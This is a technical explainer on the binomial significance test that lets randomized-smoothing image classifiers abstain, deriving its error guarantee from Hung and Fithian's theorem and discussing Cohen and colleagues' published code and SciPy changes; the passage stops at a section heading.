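# The binomial test for abstention in randomized smoothing: how it works and what its error guarantee means

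## What is a smoothed classifier, and why must its answer be estimated by sampling?

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier, typically a neural network that classifies images, into one whose answer provably stays the same under small changes to the input. It defends against adversarial perturbations, which are changes an attacker computes to make the classifier put an image in a different class while the image looks the same to a person. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, give the classic example of a small sticker on a stop sign that makes a self-driving car recognize the sign as a yield sign. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to each of many copies of the input, runs the ordinary classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common class. The noise is much larger than the perturbation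 and masks it.

Researchers have broken most other defenses proposed against such attacks. The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists randomized smoothing as one of three classes of defense that have proven resilient, along with adversarial training (training on attacked examples) and formal verification, but notes that smoothing loses some accuracy. Only a finite number of noisy copies can go through the network, so sampling error can also make the wrong class win the vote. The standard prediction procedure therefore runs a significance test on the vote counts and returns no class when the two largest counts are too close.

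### The base classifier and the smoothed classifier

Let f be the base classifier, the ordinary model. It takes an input x and returns one of K classes. For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, x is a list of 150,528 numbers. Let ε be Gaussian noise: a random list of the same length, whose entries are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Each class c then has a probability under noise,

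p_c = P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I),

and the smoothed classifier g returns the class for which that probability is largest:

g(x) = argmax over c of P(f(x + ε) = c).

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) use this definition in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They leave g(x) undefined where two classes tie for first place. Otherwise, g(x) is the most likely class, p_A is its probability, and p_B is the probability of the second most likely class.

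p_c depends only on the class that the network assigns to each noisy copy, not on the confidence score attached to that answer. A network could classify every noisy copy with 99% confidence and still split the copies evenly between "cat" and "dog", in which case p_cat and p_dog would both be 0.5.

The smoothed classifier g is hard to fool because a small shift of the input barely changes the class probabilities. The base classifier divides the input space into regions, one for each class, and p_c is the share of a Gaussian cloud around x that lies in the region of class c. Perturbing the input moves the center of the cloud, but if the perturbation is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap almost entirely. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.5, a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.1 changes each class's probability by at most about 0.08. If p_A is 0.8 and p_B is 0.1,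 no such perturbation can change g(x). The base classifier lacks this protection because its answer depends on a single point, which may lie just beside a boundary.

Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee of this sort with tools from differential privacy, and Li, Wang and colleagues proved a stronger one in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018). The guarantee of Cohen and colleagues is tight, meaning that no one can prove a larger one from p_A and p_B alone.

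The user picks the noise level σ once and keeps it for every input. More noise protects against larger perturbations but also destroys more of the image. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues had a standard accuracy of 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.50 and 44% at σ = 1.00. The researchers had trained the base classifier f on noisy images, because g can only be as good as f is under noise, and a network trained only on clean images may not classify noisy ones well.

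### Why nobody can compute the probabilities exactly

Computing p_c exactly would require integrating the Gaussian density over the region that f assigns to class c, in a space of 150,528 dimensions. This integral is easy to compute for a few very simple classifiers. If f separates two classes with a flat boundary, so that f(x) = sign(w·x + b), then p_A = Φ(|w·x + b| / (σ‖w‖)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Cohen and colleagues derive this formula and show that g is then identical to f, so smoothing gains nothing in this case.

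A neural network's boundaries are not flat, and no comparable formula exists for them. A result on a related problem suggests that the exact calculation is hard. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that counting all inputs on which a network violates a given safety property is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Even finding one such input is NP-complete. This count gives no extra weight to inputs near a particular x, whereas the Gaussian does, and the theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't prove that computing p_c exactly is infeasible for every network. But I know of no reason to expect the Gaussian version to be easier for the networks people use.

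Researchers still estimate p_A by sampling, as they did in 2019. *RRISE* (2026) describes sampling as the standard approach because p_A has no closed form. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) estimates its probabilities by sampling for the same reason, applying smoothing to perceptual hashes (short fingerprints for recognizing near-identical images).

### What sampling puts in their place

Monte Carlo sampling estimates a quantity from repeated random trials instead of calculating it exactly. Here, we draw n independent samples of noise, add each to x, run f on the n noisy copies, and count how many it assigns to each class. If f assigns n_c copies to class c, then n_c / n is an estimate of p_c.

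Sampling works where integration doesn't because its error doesn't depend on the dimension of the image. The standard error of a vote share is √(p_c(1 − p_c)/n), which depends only on p_c and the number of votes, n. With both fixed, it is the same for an input of ten numbers as for one of 150,528.

Since the noise samples are independent and all come from the same distribution, the votes are independent too, and each has probability p_c of going to class c. The K counts together then follow a multinomial distribution:

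P(n_1, …, n_K) = n! / (n_1! ⋯ n_K!) × p_1^(n_1) ⋯ p_K^(n_K).

With two classes this is the binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads in n tosses of a possibly biased coin. The probabilities p_1, …, p_K are fixed but unknown, while the counts are random and would differ in a second run on the same image.

Opinion polls have the same structure. In *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, Hung and Fithian (2016) start from a 2016 poll of 890 Iowa Republicans, in which Donald Trump had about 276 votes, Ted Cruz had about 214, and other candidates shared the rest. They treat the poll as a multinomial sample and ask whether its leader also leads among all Iowa Republicans. There is reason for doubt, because the leader of a poll has more likely than not had some luck in the draw, in which case the poll overstates his support. The same is true of the leading class in a sample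 of noisy votes.

### Why a plain majority vote is not enough

The obvious procedure is to return the leading class, the one with the most votes. Li and colleagues' algorithm does this and never abstains. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also writes the practical version of g as a majority vote, but adds abstention.

Take an input with only two classes in play, where p_A = 0.51 and p_B = 0.49, and draw n = 100 votes. The number of votes for the most likely class is binomial with n = 100 and probability 0.51, so the exact chances are:

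| Outcome of 100 votes | Probability |
|---|---|
| The most likely class leads | 54.0% |
| The two classes tie at 50 votes each | 7.8% |
| The other class leads | 38.2% |

A plain majority vote here returns a class other than g(x) more than a third of the time. The true gap between the two classes is 0.02, but the gap between their vote shares varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 0.10, five times the true gap.

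Taking more samples makes the wrong class less likely to lead, but how much it helps depends on the gap between the two classes' probabilities. For the same input, the wrong class leads in about 25% of runs at n = 1,000 and in about 2% at n = 10,000. But if the probabilities are 0.5001 and 0.4999, the wrong class still leads in about 49% of runs at n = 10,000. The user doesn't know how large the gap is, because it depends on the probabilities that the sampling is meant to estimate. So no fixed n guarantees a low error rate for the plain majority vote on every input, and an attacker can look for inputs where the gap is small.

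### Testing the lead, and abstaining

The solution is to return the leading class only when its lead is too large to attribute to chance. The null hypothesis, which the data would have to overturn, is that the two classes are equally likely and the lead is due to chance. The two-sided p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a split at least as uneven as the one in the sample, in either direction.

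Suppose the 100 votes split 53 to 47. Two equally likely classes would produce a split at least that uneven in about 62% of samples, so the p-value is 0.62 and the lead means very little. A split of 67 to 33 has a p-value of about 0.0009. (The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, a common misreading. It is calculated on the assumption that the hypothesis is true.)

The level α is a threshold that the user sets in advance. If the p-value is at most α, the test rejects the null hypothesis and the procedure returns the leading class. Otherwise, the procedure abstains, meaning it returns no class. It can abstain even when the two classes are not equally likely, as in the example, where 100 votes are too few to show the difference.

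Cohen and colleagues use this rule in a procedure called PREDICT, which either returns the leading class or abstains. The probability that it returns a class other than g(x) is at most α. PREDICT's test comes from Hung and Fithian. A companion procedure, CERTIFY, either abstains or returns a class and a radius within which g's output does not change.

The choice of α can determine whether the test abstains. In the Iowa poll, the p-value for Trump against Cruz is 0.006, which is low enough to declare Trump the true leader at α = 0.05, the level Hung and Fithian use. With the same counts, the test would abstain at α = 0.001, the level Cohen and colleagues use for PREDICT on ImageNet.

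At that stricter level, a class needs at least 67 of 100 votes when only two classes receive votes. On the input with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, the wrong class reaches 67 votes in about 2 runs out of 10,000, so the error rate falls from 38% to about 0.02%. The right class reaches 67 votes in only about 9 runs out of 10,000. PREDICT abstains in the remaining runs, about 99.9% of the total.

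## How are the class counts tallied, and why does a tie give a binomial distribution?

PREDICT takes five inputs: the base classifier f, the noise level σ, the input x, the number of noisy samples n and the level α. In the pseudocode of Cohen and colleagues, it works as follows:

1. Draw n noise samples, run f on each noisy copy of x and count the votes for each of the K classes.
2. Find the two largest counts, n_A for the leading class and n_B for the runner-up.
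3. Add them to get m = n_A + n_B, and compute the two-sided p-value of n_A under Binomial(m, 1/2), the distribution of the number of heads in m tosses of a fair coin.
4. If the p-value is at most α, return the leading class. Otherwise, abstain.

Suppose x is a photograph of a husky and n = 100. The network assigns 40 of the noisy copies to "husky", 12 to "wolf" and the other 48 to five more classes, none of which gets more than 11. Then n_A = 40, n_B = 12 and m = 52. The p-value is the probability that 52 tosses of a fair coin split 40 to 12 or more unevenly, which is about 0.00013. At α = 0.001, PREDICT returns "husky".

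The first two steps tally the votes and discard their order. This loses no information about the class probabilities, because the votes are independent and identically distributed, so any two sequences with the same counts are equally probable whatever those probabilities are.

Step 3 uses m tosses of a fair coin, although there were n votes among K classes. The fair coin and the number of tosses both follow from a calculation for two classes whose true probabilities are equal.

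### The binomial law for two fixed classes

Choose two classes before looking at any votes and number them 1 and 2. Let N_1 and N_2 be their counts, and lump all the other classes together. Each vote then has three possible outcomes: class 1 with probability p_1, class 2 with probability p_2, and something else with probability 1 − p_1 − p_2. By the multinomial formula, the probability that class 1 gets a votes and class 2 gets m − a is

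P(N_1 = a, N_2 = m − a) = n! / (a! (m − a)! (n − m)!) × p_1^a × p_2^(m − a) × (1 − p_1 − p_2)^(n − m).

The probability that the pair gets m votes in total is simpler, because each vote goes to one of the two classes with probability p_1 + p_2:

P(N_1 + N_2 = m) = n! / (m! (n − m)!) × (p_1 + p_2)^m × (1 − p_1 − p_2)^(n − m).

Dividing the first probability by the second gives the probability of the split once the total m is known. The factors n!, (n − m)! and (1 − p_1 − p_2)^(n − m) appear in both and cancel, which leaves

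P(N_1 = a | N_1 + N_2 = m) = m! / (a! (m − a)!) × q^a × (1 − q)^(m − a), where q = p_1 / (p_1 + p_2).

N_1 follows the Binomial(m, q) distribution. If the two classes are equally likely, q is 1/2 and N_1 has the same distribution as the number of heads in m tosses of a fair coin.

The same result follows from considering one vote at a time. If a vote went to class 1 or class 2, the probability that it went to class 1 is p_1 / (p_1 + p_2). The votes are independent, so m such votes are equivalent to m independent tosses of a coin with that bias. If the true probabilities of "husky" and "wolf" were 0.40 and 0.12, the coin would land on "husky" about 77% of the time.

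### Why the other classes drop out

The probabilities of the other classes enter only through the factor (1 − p_1 − p_2)^(n − m), which cancels, so the result is the same whether there is one other class or 998, and however the remaining votes are divided among them. Hung and Fithian hold fixed the count of each other class, as well as the pair's total, and get the same binomial distribution. In their Iowa example, Trump and Cruz had 490 votes between them. The test leaves out the 400 people who gave some other answer and compares Trump's 276 votes with Binomial(490, 0.5).

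Fixing the two classes' total count, m, also removes the need to know their common probability. Under the null hypothesis, p_1 and p_2 are equal, but their value is unspecified, and the size of the lead that chance alone produces depends on it. With n = 100, two classes with probability 0.45 each receive about 90 votes between them, and the difference between their counts has a standard deviation of about 9.5. Two classes with probability 0.05 each receive about 10 votes between them, and the standard deviation is about 3.2. A lead of 12 votes would be unremarkable in the first case and very surprising in the second. Once m is known, the split follows Binomial(m, 1/2) in both cases.

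The total m is itself random and would differ in a second run, but this does no harm. Suppose that classes 1 and 2 are equally likely and that, for every possible m, the test rejects the null hypothesis with probability at most α. The overall probability of rejection is the average of these conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each m is:

P(reject) = Σ over m of P(N_1 + N_2 = m) × P(reject | N_1 + N_2 = m) ≤ α.

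An average of numbers that are all at most α is at most α.

### From the binomial law to the p-value

Let Bin(m, 1/2) stand for a random number with the fair-coin distribution. The two-sided p-value is

p = min(1, 2 × P(Bin(m, 1/2) ≥ n_A)).

Suppose ten votes split 8 to 2, so m = 10. Ten tosses of a fair coin can produce 2^10 = 1,024 equally likely sequences. Of these, 45 have exactly eight heads, 10 have nine and 1 has ten, so 56 have at least eight. The two-sided p-value is 2 × 56 / 1,024, or about 0.11.

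The factor of 2 is needed because either class could have taken the lead. If two classes are equally likely and share 100 votes, each has a 0.00044 probability of getting 67 or more, so the probability of a split at least that uneven is 0.00087. Counting only the tail for the class that turned out to be ahead would give half the correct probability.

The minimum is needed only when the two counts are equal. The outcome m/2 then belongs to both tails, so doubling counts it twice and gives a number above 1. A lead of a single vote gives a p-value of exactly 1, because every split of an odd number of votes is at least that uneven.

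### How large the lead must be

The table gives the smallest count the leading class needs for PREDICT to return it at α = 0.001, for several values of m. The last column shows the p-value after one vote moves from the leading class to the runner-up. In each row, that change is enough to make PREDICT abstain.

| Votes for the two classes, m | Fewest votes the leading class needs | Share of m | p-value | p-value with one vote fewer |
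|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 100% | 0.00098 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 18 | 90% | 0.00040 | 0.0026 |
| 52 | 39 | 75% | 0.00041 | 0.0012 |
| 100 | 67 | 67% | 0.00087 | 0.0018 |
| 1,000 | 553 | 55.3% | 0.00089 | 0.0011 |
| 10,000 | 5,166 | 51.7% | 0.00093 | 0.001001 |

At m = 100, PREDICT abstains even on a split of 66 to 34. In the instructions for their code, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter give 510 votes to 490 as an example of a close call. The p-value for that split is about 0.55, and PREDICT would abstain unless at least 43 of the runner-up's votes went to the leading class instead.

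For large m, the leading class needs a lead of slightly more than 3.29 × √m votes. This is because the difference between the counts of two equally likely classes has a standard deviation of √m, and a normal distribution falls more than 3.29 standard deviations from its mean with probability 0.001. The approximation gives 33 votes at m = 100, 104 at m = 1,000 and 329 at m = 10,000, compared with the exact figures of 34, 106 and 332 in the table. Because the required lead grows more slowly than m, the required share falls toward one half.

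At α = 0.001, PREDICT needs at least eleven votes to return a class. If all m votes agree, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)^m, which is 0.00195 for ten votes and 0.00098 for eleven. With n = 10, PREDICT therefore abstains on every input. At α = 0.05, six unanimous votes are enough.

Because counts are whole numbers, the p-value jumps from one possible split to the next and rarely equals α exactly. With α = 0.001, m = 100 and two equally likely classes, the test rejects with probability 0.00087. With m = 12, it rejects only when all 12 votes go to the same class, which has probability 0.00049. Hung and Fithian assume a random decision at the threshold, which raises the rejection probability to exactly α. PREDICT abstains there instead, so it is slightly stricter than necessary.

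### A leader without a majority

In the husky example, PREDICT returned the leading class even though it had only 40% of the votes, because g(x) is the most likely class, which need not have a probability above one half. The test compares the leading class's 40 votes with the runner-up's 12. The threshold at m = 52 is 39 votes, so "husky" passes by one vote.

More extreme cases are possible with many classes. Suppose n = 100, one class has 14 votes, and the other 86 votes go to 86 different classes. Then n_A = 14, n_B = 1 and m = 15. The p-value is 0.00098, and PREDICT returns a class that got 14% of the votes. A real network is unlikely to scatter its answers so widely, but the example shows how little the leading class's share of all n votes matters.

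CERTIFY is stricter because it returns a class only if it can show that the class's probability is above one half. If the leading class has a true probability of 0.4, CERTIFY will abstain unless the sample is misleading, which is rare. One procedure can therefore return a class while the other abstains, without either being wrong.

Hung and Fithian compare their method with an older one that does not adapt to m. Gupta and Nagel (1967) require a lead that depends only on the number of votes n, the number of classes K and α. This lead must be large enough for the worst case, which is usually two equally likely classes that get all the votes, because the lead between them varies most in that case. For n = 100 and α = 0.001, the required lead is about 31 votes. The husky leads by 28, so the older method would not declare it the winner, but the binomial test would, because it needs a lead of only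 26.

Hung and Fithian also calculate how much this matters in a poll of 50 people with ten candidates, where one candidate has 30% support and the other nine share the rest equally. With both methods set to a 5% error rate, their method identifies the best candidate about 30% of the time and the older method does so about 10% of the time. With only two candidates, the methods are the same.

### The published code

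Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published PREDICT as the `predict` method of a Python class called `Smooth`. Microsoft's *core.py* contains a copy. The method follows the pseudocode closely, with some practical additions.

The code processes the noisy copies in batches because a graphics card may not have room for all of them at once. With n = 1,000 and a batch size of 400, the values in the code's example command, it runs batches of 400, 400 and 200. For each batch, it repeats the image, adds fresh noise to every copy, finds the highest-scoring class for each copy and adds the results to a list of K counts. The batch size doesn't affect the distribution of the counts.

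Before drawing any noise, the code switches the network to evaluation mode. Many image classifiers contain batch normalization layers, which in training mode rescale each image using the other images in its batch. The predicted class of one noisy copy would then depend on the noise in the others, so the votes would not be independent and the binomial distribution would not apply.

The code then sorts the counts, takes the two largest, and passes n_A and m to `binom_test`, a function from SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing. If the result is greater than α, the method returns −1 to signal an abstention. Otherwise, it returns the number of the leading class.

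SciPy describes `binom_test` as an exact test, meaning it adds up binomial probabilities instead of approximating them with a normal curve. Near the threshold, this difference can decide whether PREDICT abstains. For a split of 5,165 to 4,835, the simplest normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.00097, so PREDICT would return a class at α = 0.001. The exact p-value is 0.001001, so PREDICT abstains.

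SciPy defines the two-sided p-value for a general coin as the total probability of all outcomes no more likely than the one observed. For a fair coin, this agrees with the formula above because the distribution is symmetric, so these outcomes form two equal tails. SciPy's code compares the probabilities with a tolerance of one part in ten million. Without it, a rounding error could make the mirror image of the observed split look slightly more likely than the split itself, and the sum would leave it out.

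### Running the code today

The published code no longer runs unmodified on current versions of SciPy, because version 1.12.0 removed the binomial test function that the code calls. The original repository was last changed in May 2019, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. SciPy later added a similarly named replacement, *binomtest*, in version 1.7.0. The old function returned only a number, and a developer explained on the SciPy-Dev mailing list that the team wanted an object with its own methods. The new result can, for example, also compute a confidence interval.

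Microsoft's copy imports `binom_test` at the top of the file, so with SciPy 1.12.0 or later it stops with an error before it classifies anything. To repair it, a user must import the new function and replace the old call with

`binomtest(count1, count1 + count2, p=0.5).pvalue`

where `count1` and `count2` are n_A and n_B. The ending `.pvalue` is necessary because the new function returns an object. A user who forgets it will get another error, since Python cannot tell whether that object is greater than α.

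Other mistakes produce wrong answers without an error message. For example, using the one-sided test in SciPy's function would halve the p-value and let a split of 66 to 34 pass at α = 0.001.

Passing n in place of m is much worse. Suppose the two largest counts are 20 and 19 out of 100. The correct p-value is 1, because the lead is a single vote. But a two-sided test of 20 heads in 100 tosses gives a p-value of about one in a billion, because 20 is so far below 50. The code would then return the leading class when it should abstain.

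### Ties in the counts

So far, a tie has meant that two classes have the same true probability. Two classes can also receive the same number of votes, and PREDICT needs no special rule for this.

If two or more classes tie for first place, n_A = n_B and the p-value is 1. PREDICT then abstains at any α below 1, so it doesn't matter how the sorting function orders the tied classes. A plain majority vote would instead have to pick one of them by some arbitrary rule.

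If two classes tie for second place, the code can take either as the runner-up. Their counts are equal, so n_B, m and the p-value are the same either way, and the output never includes the runner-up. When all n votes agree, every other class ties for second place with zero votes, and the calculation still works with n_B = 0.

Hung and Fithian break ties at random because their proof requires exactly one winner in every sample. In PREDICT, the sorting function can put tied classes in any order, since PREDICT never returns a class that is tied for the lead.

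### The pair was not fixed in advance

The binomial distribution above holds for two classes chosen before the vote. PREDICT picks the two classes with the largest counts after the vote, which changes the distribution. The count of a fixed class under Binomial(m, 1/2) is below m/2 nearly half the time, but n_A is never below m/2 because it is the larger of the two counts.

With K = 2 classes, there is only one possible pair, and the data decide only which class leads. The factor of 2 in the p-value accounts for that. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, there are 499,500 possible pairs, and the p-value formula does not correct for using the data to pick one of them.

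Choosing which two classes to compare by their counts can make a test invalid. Suppose ten classes are equally likely and n = 1,000. Each class gets 100 votes on average, but the highest count is typically about 115 and the lowest about 85. A binomial test between those two classes gives a p-value of about 0.04. A p-value this low would occur at most 4% of the time for a pair fixed in advance, but it is typical when the pair is chosen for having the highest and lowest counts.

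PREDICT compares the highest count with the second highest, which chance has usually inflated too. This makes a false positive less likely than in a comparison with the lowest count, but it doesn't prove that the error rate stays below α. A theorem of Hung and Fithian proves that it does, without further correction, for any number of classes.

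## Why does the test stay valid when the data choose the two classes?

The class with the most votes in a sample usually leads partly by chance. With two equally likely classes and 100 votes, the leader gets about 54 votes on average, so if we test its count as an ordinary draw from Binomial(100, 1/2), we will declare a winner too often.

With two classes, the two-tailed test already corrects for using the data to pick the leading class. At α = 0.001, a one-tailed test of whichever class leads would require only 66 votes and return a winner in 0.18% of samples, nearly 2α. PREDICT's two-tailed test requires 67 votes and returns a winner in 0.09% of samples.

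The test needs no further correction when there are more than two classes, even though more classes then have a chance to lead by luck. The usual correction, Bonferroni, would divide α by the number of comparisons the data could have picked. ImageNet has 499,500 pairs of classes, so α would fall from 0.001 to about 0.000000002, and PREDICT would need 30 unanimous votes instead of 11 to return a class.

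A small example suggests that the test stays valid when the data choose the two classes. With 12 votes, α = 0.05 and two equally likely classes, the test rejects when the split is 10 to 2 or more uneven, which happens in 3.9% of samples. With three equally likely classes, it rejects in only 0.16% of samples. The third class makes a false winner rarer because the runner-up is now whichever of the other two classes got more votes, so it tends to be close behind the leader.

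The guarantee has to hold for every set of class probabilities, not just equal ones. This includes sets where the most likely class is only slightly more probable than many others.

### What Hung and Fithian prove

The first part of Hung and Fithian's Theorem 1 gives this guarantee. For votes, it states that if class j is not the most likely class, then

P(the test rejects | class j leads) ≤ α.

This holds for any number of classes and votes and any class probabilities. The test rejects when the two-sided p-value for the leader against the runner-up is at most α, and PREDICT then returns the leader.

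The condition "class j leads" is what makes a correction for the number of classes unnecessary. PREDICT returns a wrong class only if some wrong class leads and the test then rejects, so

P(wrong class returned) = Σ over wrong classes j of P(j leads) × P(the test rejects | j leads).

If every conditional probability on the right is at most α, the sum is at most α times the probability that a wrong class leads. Only one class can lead in a given sample, so the probabilities P(j leads) add up to at most 1, and the sum is at most α however many classes there are. The Bonferroni correction instead allows for errors in all the comparisons at once.

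We now prove the conditional bound. The argument follows Hung and Fithian's but works directly with vote counts, whereas they start with continuous data and then adapt the proof.

### A p-value against each rival

Let class 1 be the class with the most votes, n_A, and suppose it is not the most likely class. Then at least one other class is at least as likely as class 1, but the user doesn't know which. The proof therefore constructs a separate p-value against each of the K − 1 other classes.

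We can fix the votes of every class except class 1 and one rival, class j, and also fix the total votes for those two. If the two classes are equally likely, their votes split like tosses of a fair coin, as the previous section showed. But we test class 1 only because it leads, which rules out any split that would have put it behind class j or another class. Class 1's vote count therefore follows a truncated binomial distribution, with the lower part removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to add up to 1.

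The p-value against class j is the tail of this truncated distribution:

p-value against j = P(class 1 gets at least n_A of the shared votes) / P(class 1 leads).

Both probabilities are for a fair coin. If class j is more likely than class 1, high counts for class 1 are rarer than with a fair coin, and the p-value is at most α even less often. So, given that class 1 leads, the p-value for any rival at least as likely as class 1 is at most α with probability at most α. This remains true after averaging over the counts held fixed.

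The test should reject only if the p-value against every rival is at most α, which is the same as requiring the largest p-value to be at most α. Suppose class 7 is the most likely class. A false rejection then requires the p-value against class 7 to be at most α, which happens with probability at most α. Hung and Fithian credit this step to Berger (1982). The test needs no correction for multiple comparisons because each additional rival can only make rejection harder.

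Suppose three classes receive 60, 30 and 10 votes. The test of class 1 against the runner-up keeps the third class's 10 votes fixed, which leaves 90 for the first two classes to share. If a fair coin decides each of those 90 votes, class 1 leads with probability exactly 1/2, because it leads when it gets more than 45 and a random tie-break decides a split of 45 to 45. The probability that it gets 60 or more is 0.00103. Dividing this by the probability that it leads gives a p-value of 0.00103 / 0.5, or about 0.0021.

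When class 1 is compared with the third class, the runner-up's 30 votes stay fixed, and classes 1 and 3 share 70 votes. Class 1 again leads with probability 1/2. It gets 60 or more of the 70 votes with probability 0.0000000004, so the p-value is 0.0000000008.

The larger p-value, from the runner-up, is 0.0021, so the test rejects at α = 0.01 but not at α = 0.001. If one more vote had gone to the leader instead of the runner-up, the p-value would have been 0.00097, and PREDICT would have returned the class at α = 0.001 too.

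### Why the lower-ranked classes need a proof

The runner-up does not always give the largest p-value, even though the leader's margin over it is smallest. The truncation can inflate the p-value against a lower-ranked class far more.

With counts of 45, 40 and 15, classes 1 and 3 share 60 votes, and an ordinary two-sided test of 45 against 15 gives a p-value of 0.00013. But with the runner-up's count fixed at 40, class 1 leads only if it gets at least 40 of those 60 votes, which has a probability below 1% if each vote is a fair coin flip. Given that class 1 leads, a count of 45 is much less surprising. Dividing the one-sided tail probability by the small probability of leading multiplies it by about 200, compared with 2 in the example with 60, 30 and 10 votes, and the p-value against class 3 rises to about 0.014.

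The p-value against the runner-up is still larger, at about 0.66. Hung and Fithian prove that this holds for all counts by comparing how evenly the votes are spread in the samples that contribute to each p-value.

### Majorization and Schur-concavity

Majorization means that one list of numbers is more uneven than another with the same total. The first list majorizes the second if, after both are sorted from largest to smallest, its running totals are never below the second's.

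The counts (60, 30, 10) majorize (50, 30, 20) because their running totals, 60, 90 and 100, are at least as large as 50, 80 and 100 at every position. Some lists can't be ranked this way. Neither (60, 20, 20) nor (50, 45, 5) majorizes the other, because their running totals are 60, 80 and 100 for the first list and 50, 95 and 100 for the second.

A function is Schur-concave if it never gets smaller when a list is replaced by one that it majorizes. In other words, more even lists have values at least as high. The function that matters here is the multinomial coefficient,

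W(n_1, …, n_K) = n! / (n_1! ⋯ n_K!),

which counts the orders in which the votes could have arrived. With four votes and two classes, a 4–0 split can arise in one order, a 3–1 split in four and a 2–2 split in six.

The multinomial coefficient is Schur-concave because moving a vote from a larger class to a smaller one never reduces it. If the classes have x and y votes, the move replaces x! y! with (x − 1)! (y + 1)! in the denominator, so it multiplies the coefficient by x / (y + 1), which is at least 1 whenever x is larger than y. Such moves can turn any list of counts into any list it majorizes.

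### Why the runner-up gives the largest p-value

If class 1 and its rival are equally likely, every order of the votes is equally probable once the other counts are fixed. Each p-value is then a ratio of numbers of orders. Let S_up be the number of orders in which class 1 has its observed count or more, and S_down the number in which it still leads but with fewer votes. Then

p-value = S_up / (S_up + S_down).

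When an order ends in a tie for the lead, a random draw decides which class leads, so the order counts in S_down as only a fraction, which is one half for a two-way tie.

Let n_B be the runner-up's count and n_C the count of any lower-ranked rival. PREDICT never returns a class tied for the lead, so we can assume n_A > n_B.

For S_up, class 1 gains t votes from the rival under comparison. The new counts are

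- (n_A + t, n_B − t, n_C) if the votes come from the runner-up, and
- (n_A + t, n_B, n_C − t) if they come from the lower-ranked class.

Taking votes from the runner-up leaves the remaining counts more even than taking them from the other class, because the runner-up has more votes. By Schur-concavity, the multinomial coefficient is then at least as large. This holds for every t, so S_up is at least as large in the comparison with the runner-up.

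For S_down, class 1 loses t votes to the rival, and the new counts are

- (n_A − t, n_B + t, n_C) if the votes go to the runner-up, and
- (n_A − t, n_B, n_C + t) if they go to the lower-ranked class.

Now the lower-ranked class gives the more even counts and the larger coefficient. Its sum also has at least as many terms. Class 1 stays ahead of the runner-up only if fewer than (n_A − n_B)/2 votes move from class 1 to the runner-up, and at least as many can move to a lower-ranked class without class 1 losing the lead. S_down is therefore at least as large for the lower-ranked class as for the runner-up.

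So the runner-up has the larger S_up and the smaller S_down. Both make its p-value larger, which means no lower-ranked class can have a larger p-value than the runner-up.

The differences can be large. For example, three classes might start with 60, 30 and 10 votes. If class 1 gains five votes, the counts (65, 25, 10), where the votes come from class 2, can arise in 566 times as many orders as (65, 30, 5), where they come from class 3. If class 1 instead loses five votes, the counts (55, 30, 15), where the votes go to class 3, can arise in 108 times as many orders as (55, 35, 10), where they go to class 2.

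### Why the truncated p-value is the two-sided p-value

The test now needs only the p-value against the runner-up. Classes 1 and 2 together have m = n_A + n_B votes, and every other class has at most n_B votes, which is less than m/2. Whichever of the two gets more than half of the m votes therefore leads the whole sample. If a fair coin assigns each of these votes, class 1 leads with probability 1/2. This probability is still exactly 1/2 for even m, because the random tie-break gives class 1 the lead in half of the equal splits.

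Dividing the tail by 1/2 doubles it:

p-value against the runner-up = 2 × P(Bin(m, 1/2) ≥ n_A).

This is the two-sided p-value that PREDICT computes. The previous section explained the factor of 2 by symmetry between two fixed classes, but it also fully corrects for choosing the leader and the runner-up from the data. Computing all K − 1 truncated p-values and taking the largest would give the same number.

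### From the theorem to the error bound for PREDICT

Cohen and colleagues state the guarantee for PREDICT as their Proposition 1: with probability at least 1 − α, PREDICT either returns g(x) or abstains. They prove it by writing the probability of an error as a product,

P(PREDICT returns a class other than g(x)) = P(g(x) does not lead) × P(PREDICT does not abstain | g(x) does not lead).

The second factor is at most α by Hung and Fithian's theorem. Cohen and colleagues replace the first factor with its upper bound of 1, so the product is at most α.

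Keeping the first factor gives a slightly stronger bound, because the most likely class leads with probability at least 1/K. Hung and Fithian prove the 1/K minimum by swapping counts. If another class j leads in a sample, swapping its count with that of the most likely class puts the most likely class in the lead. The swap multiplies the probability of the counts by (p_A / p_j)^(N_j − N_A), where N_j and N_A are the two classes' counts before the swap. This multiplier is at least 1 because p_A is larger than p_j and N_j is at least N_A.

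Each sample that class j leads thus has a partner, at least as probable, that the most likely class leads. No class can lead more often than the most likely one. The K probabilities of leading add up to 1, so the largest is at least 1/K, and

P(PREDICT returns a class other than g(x)) ≤ α × P(g(x) does not lead) ≤ α(1 − 1/K).

At α = 0.001, the bound is 0.0005 for two classes, 0.0009 for ten and 0.000999 for ImageNet's 1,000, so the improvement matters only when there are few classes. The middle expression is more useful because it shows that the error rate is far below α on an input where the most likely class almost always leads. For example, if g(x) fails to lead in 1% of runs, PREDICT returns a wrong class in at most 0.001% of all runs.

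### The conditional error is a limit, not a fixed value

In their proof, Cohen and colleagues write that the conditional probability of not abstaining, given that g(x) does not lead, is exactly α. This is too strong. Their proposition still holds because it needs only an upper bound, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the test accepts exactly one in a thousand wrong leaders.

PREDICT's rejection rate is usually a little below α, even with two equally likely classes, because PREDICT does not randomize its decision at the threshold.

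The limit is also for the worst case, in which the leader and its rival are equally likely. When the leader is less likely than its rival, a large lead is rarer. For the input with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, the wrong class gets at least 67 of 100 votes with probability 0.0002. It leads, counting half of the ties, with probability 0.42. The probability of a wrong answer, given that the wrong class leads, is therefore about 0.0005, half of α. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it is about 0.000002.

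### When two classes are exactly tied

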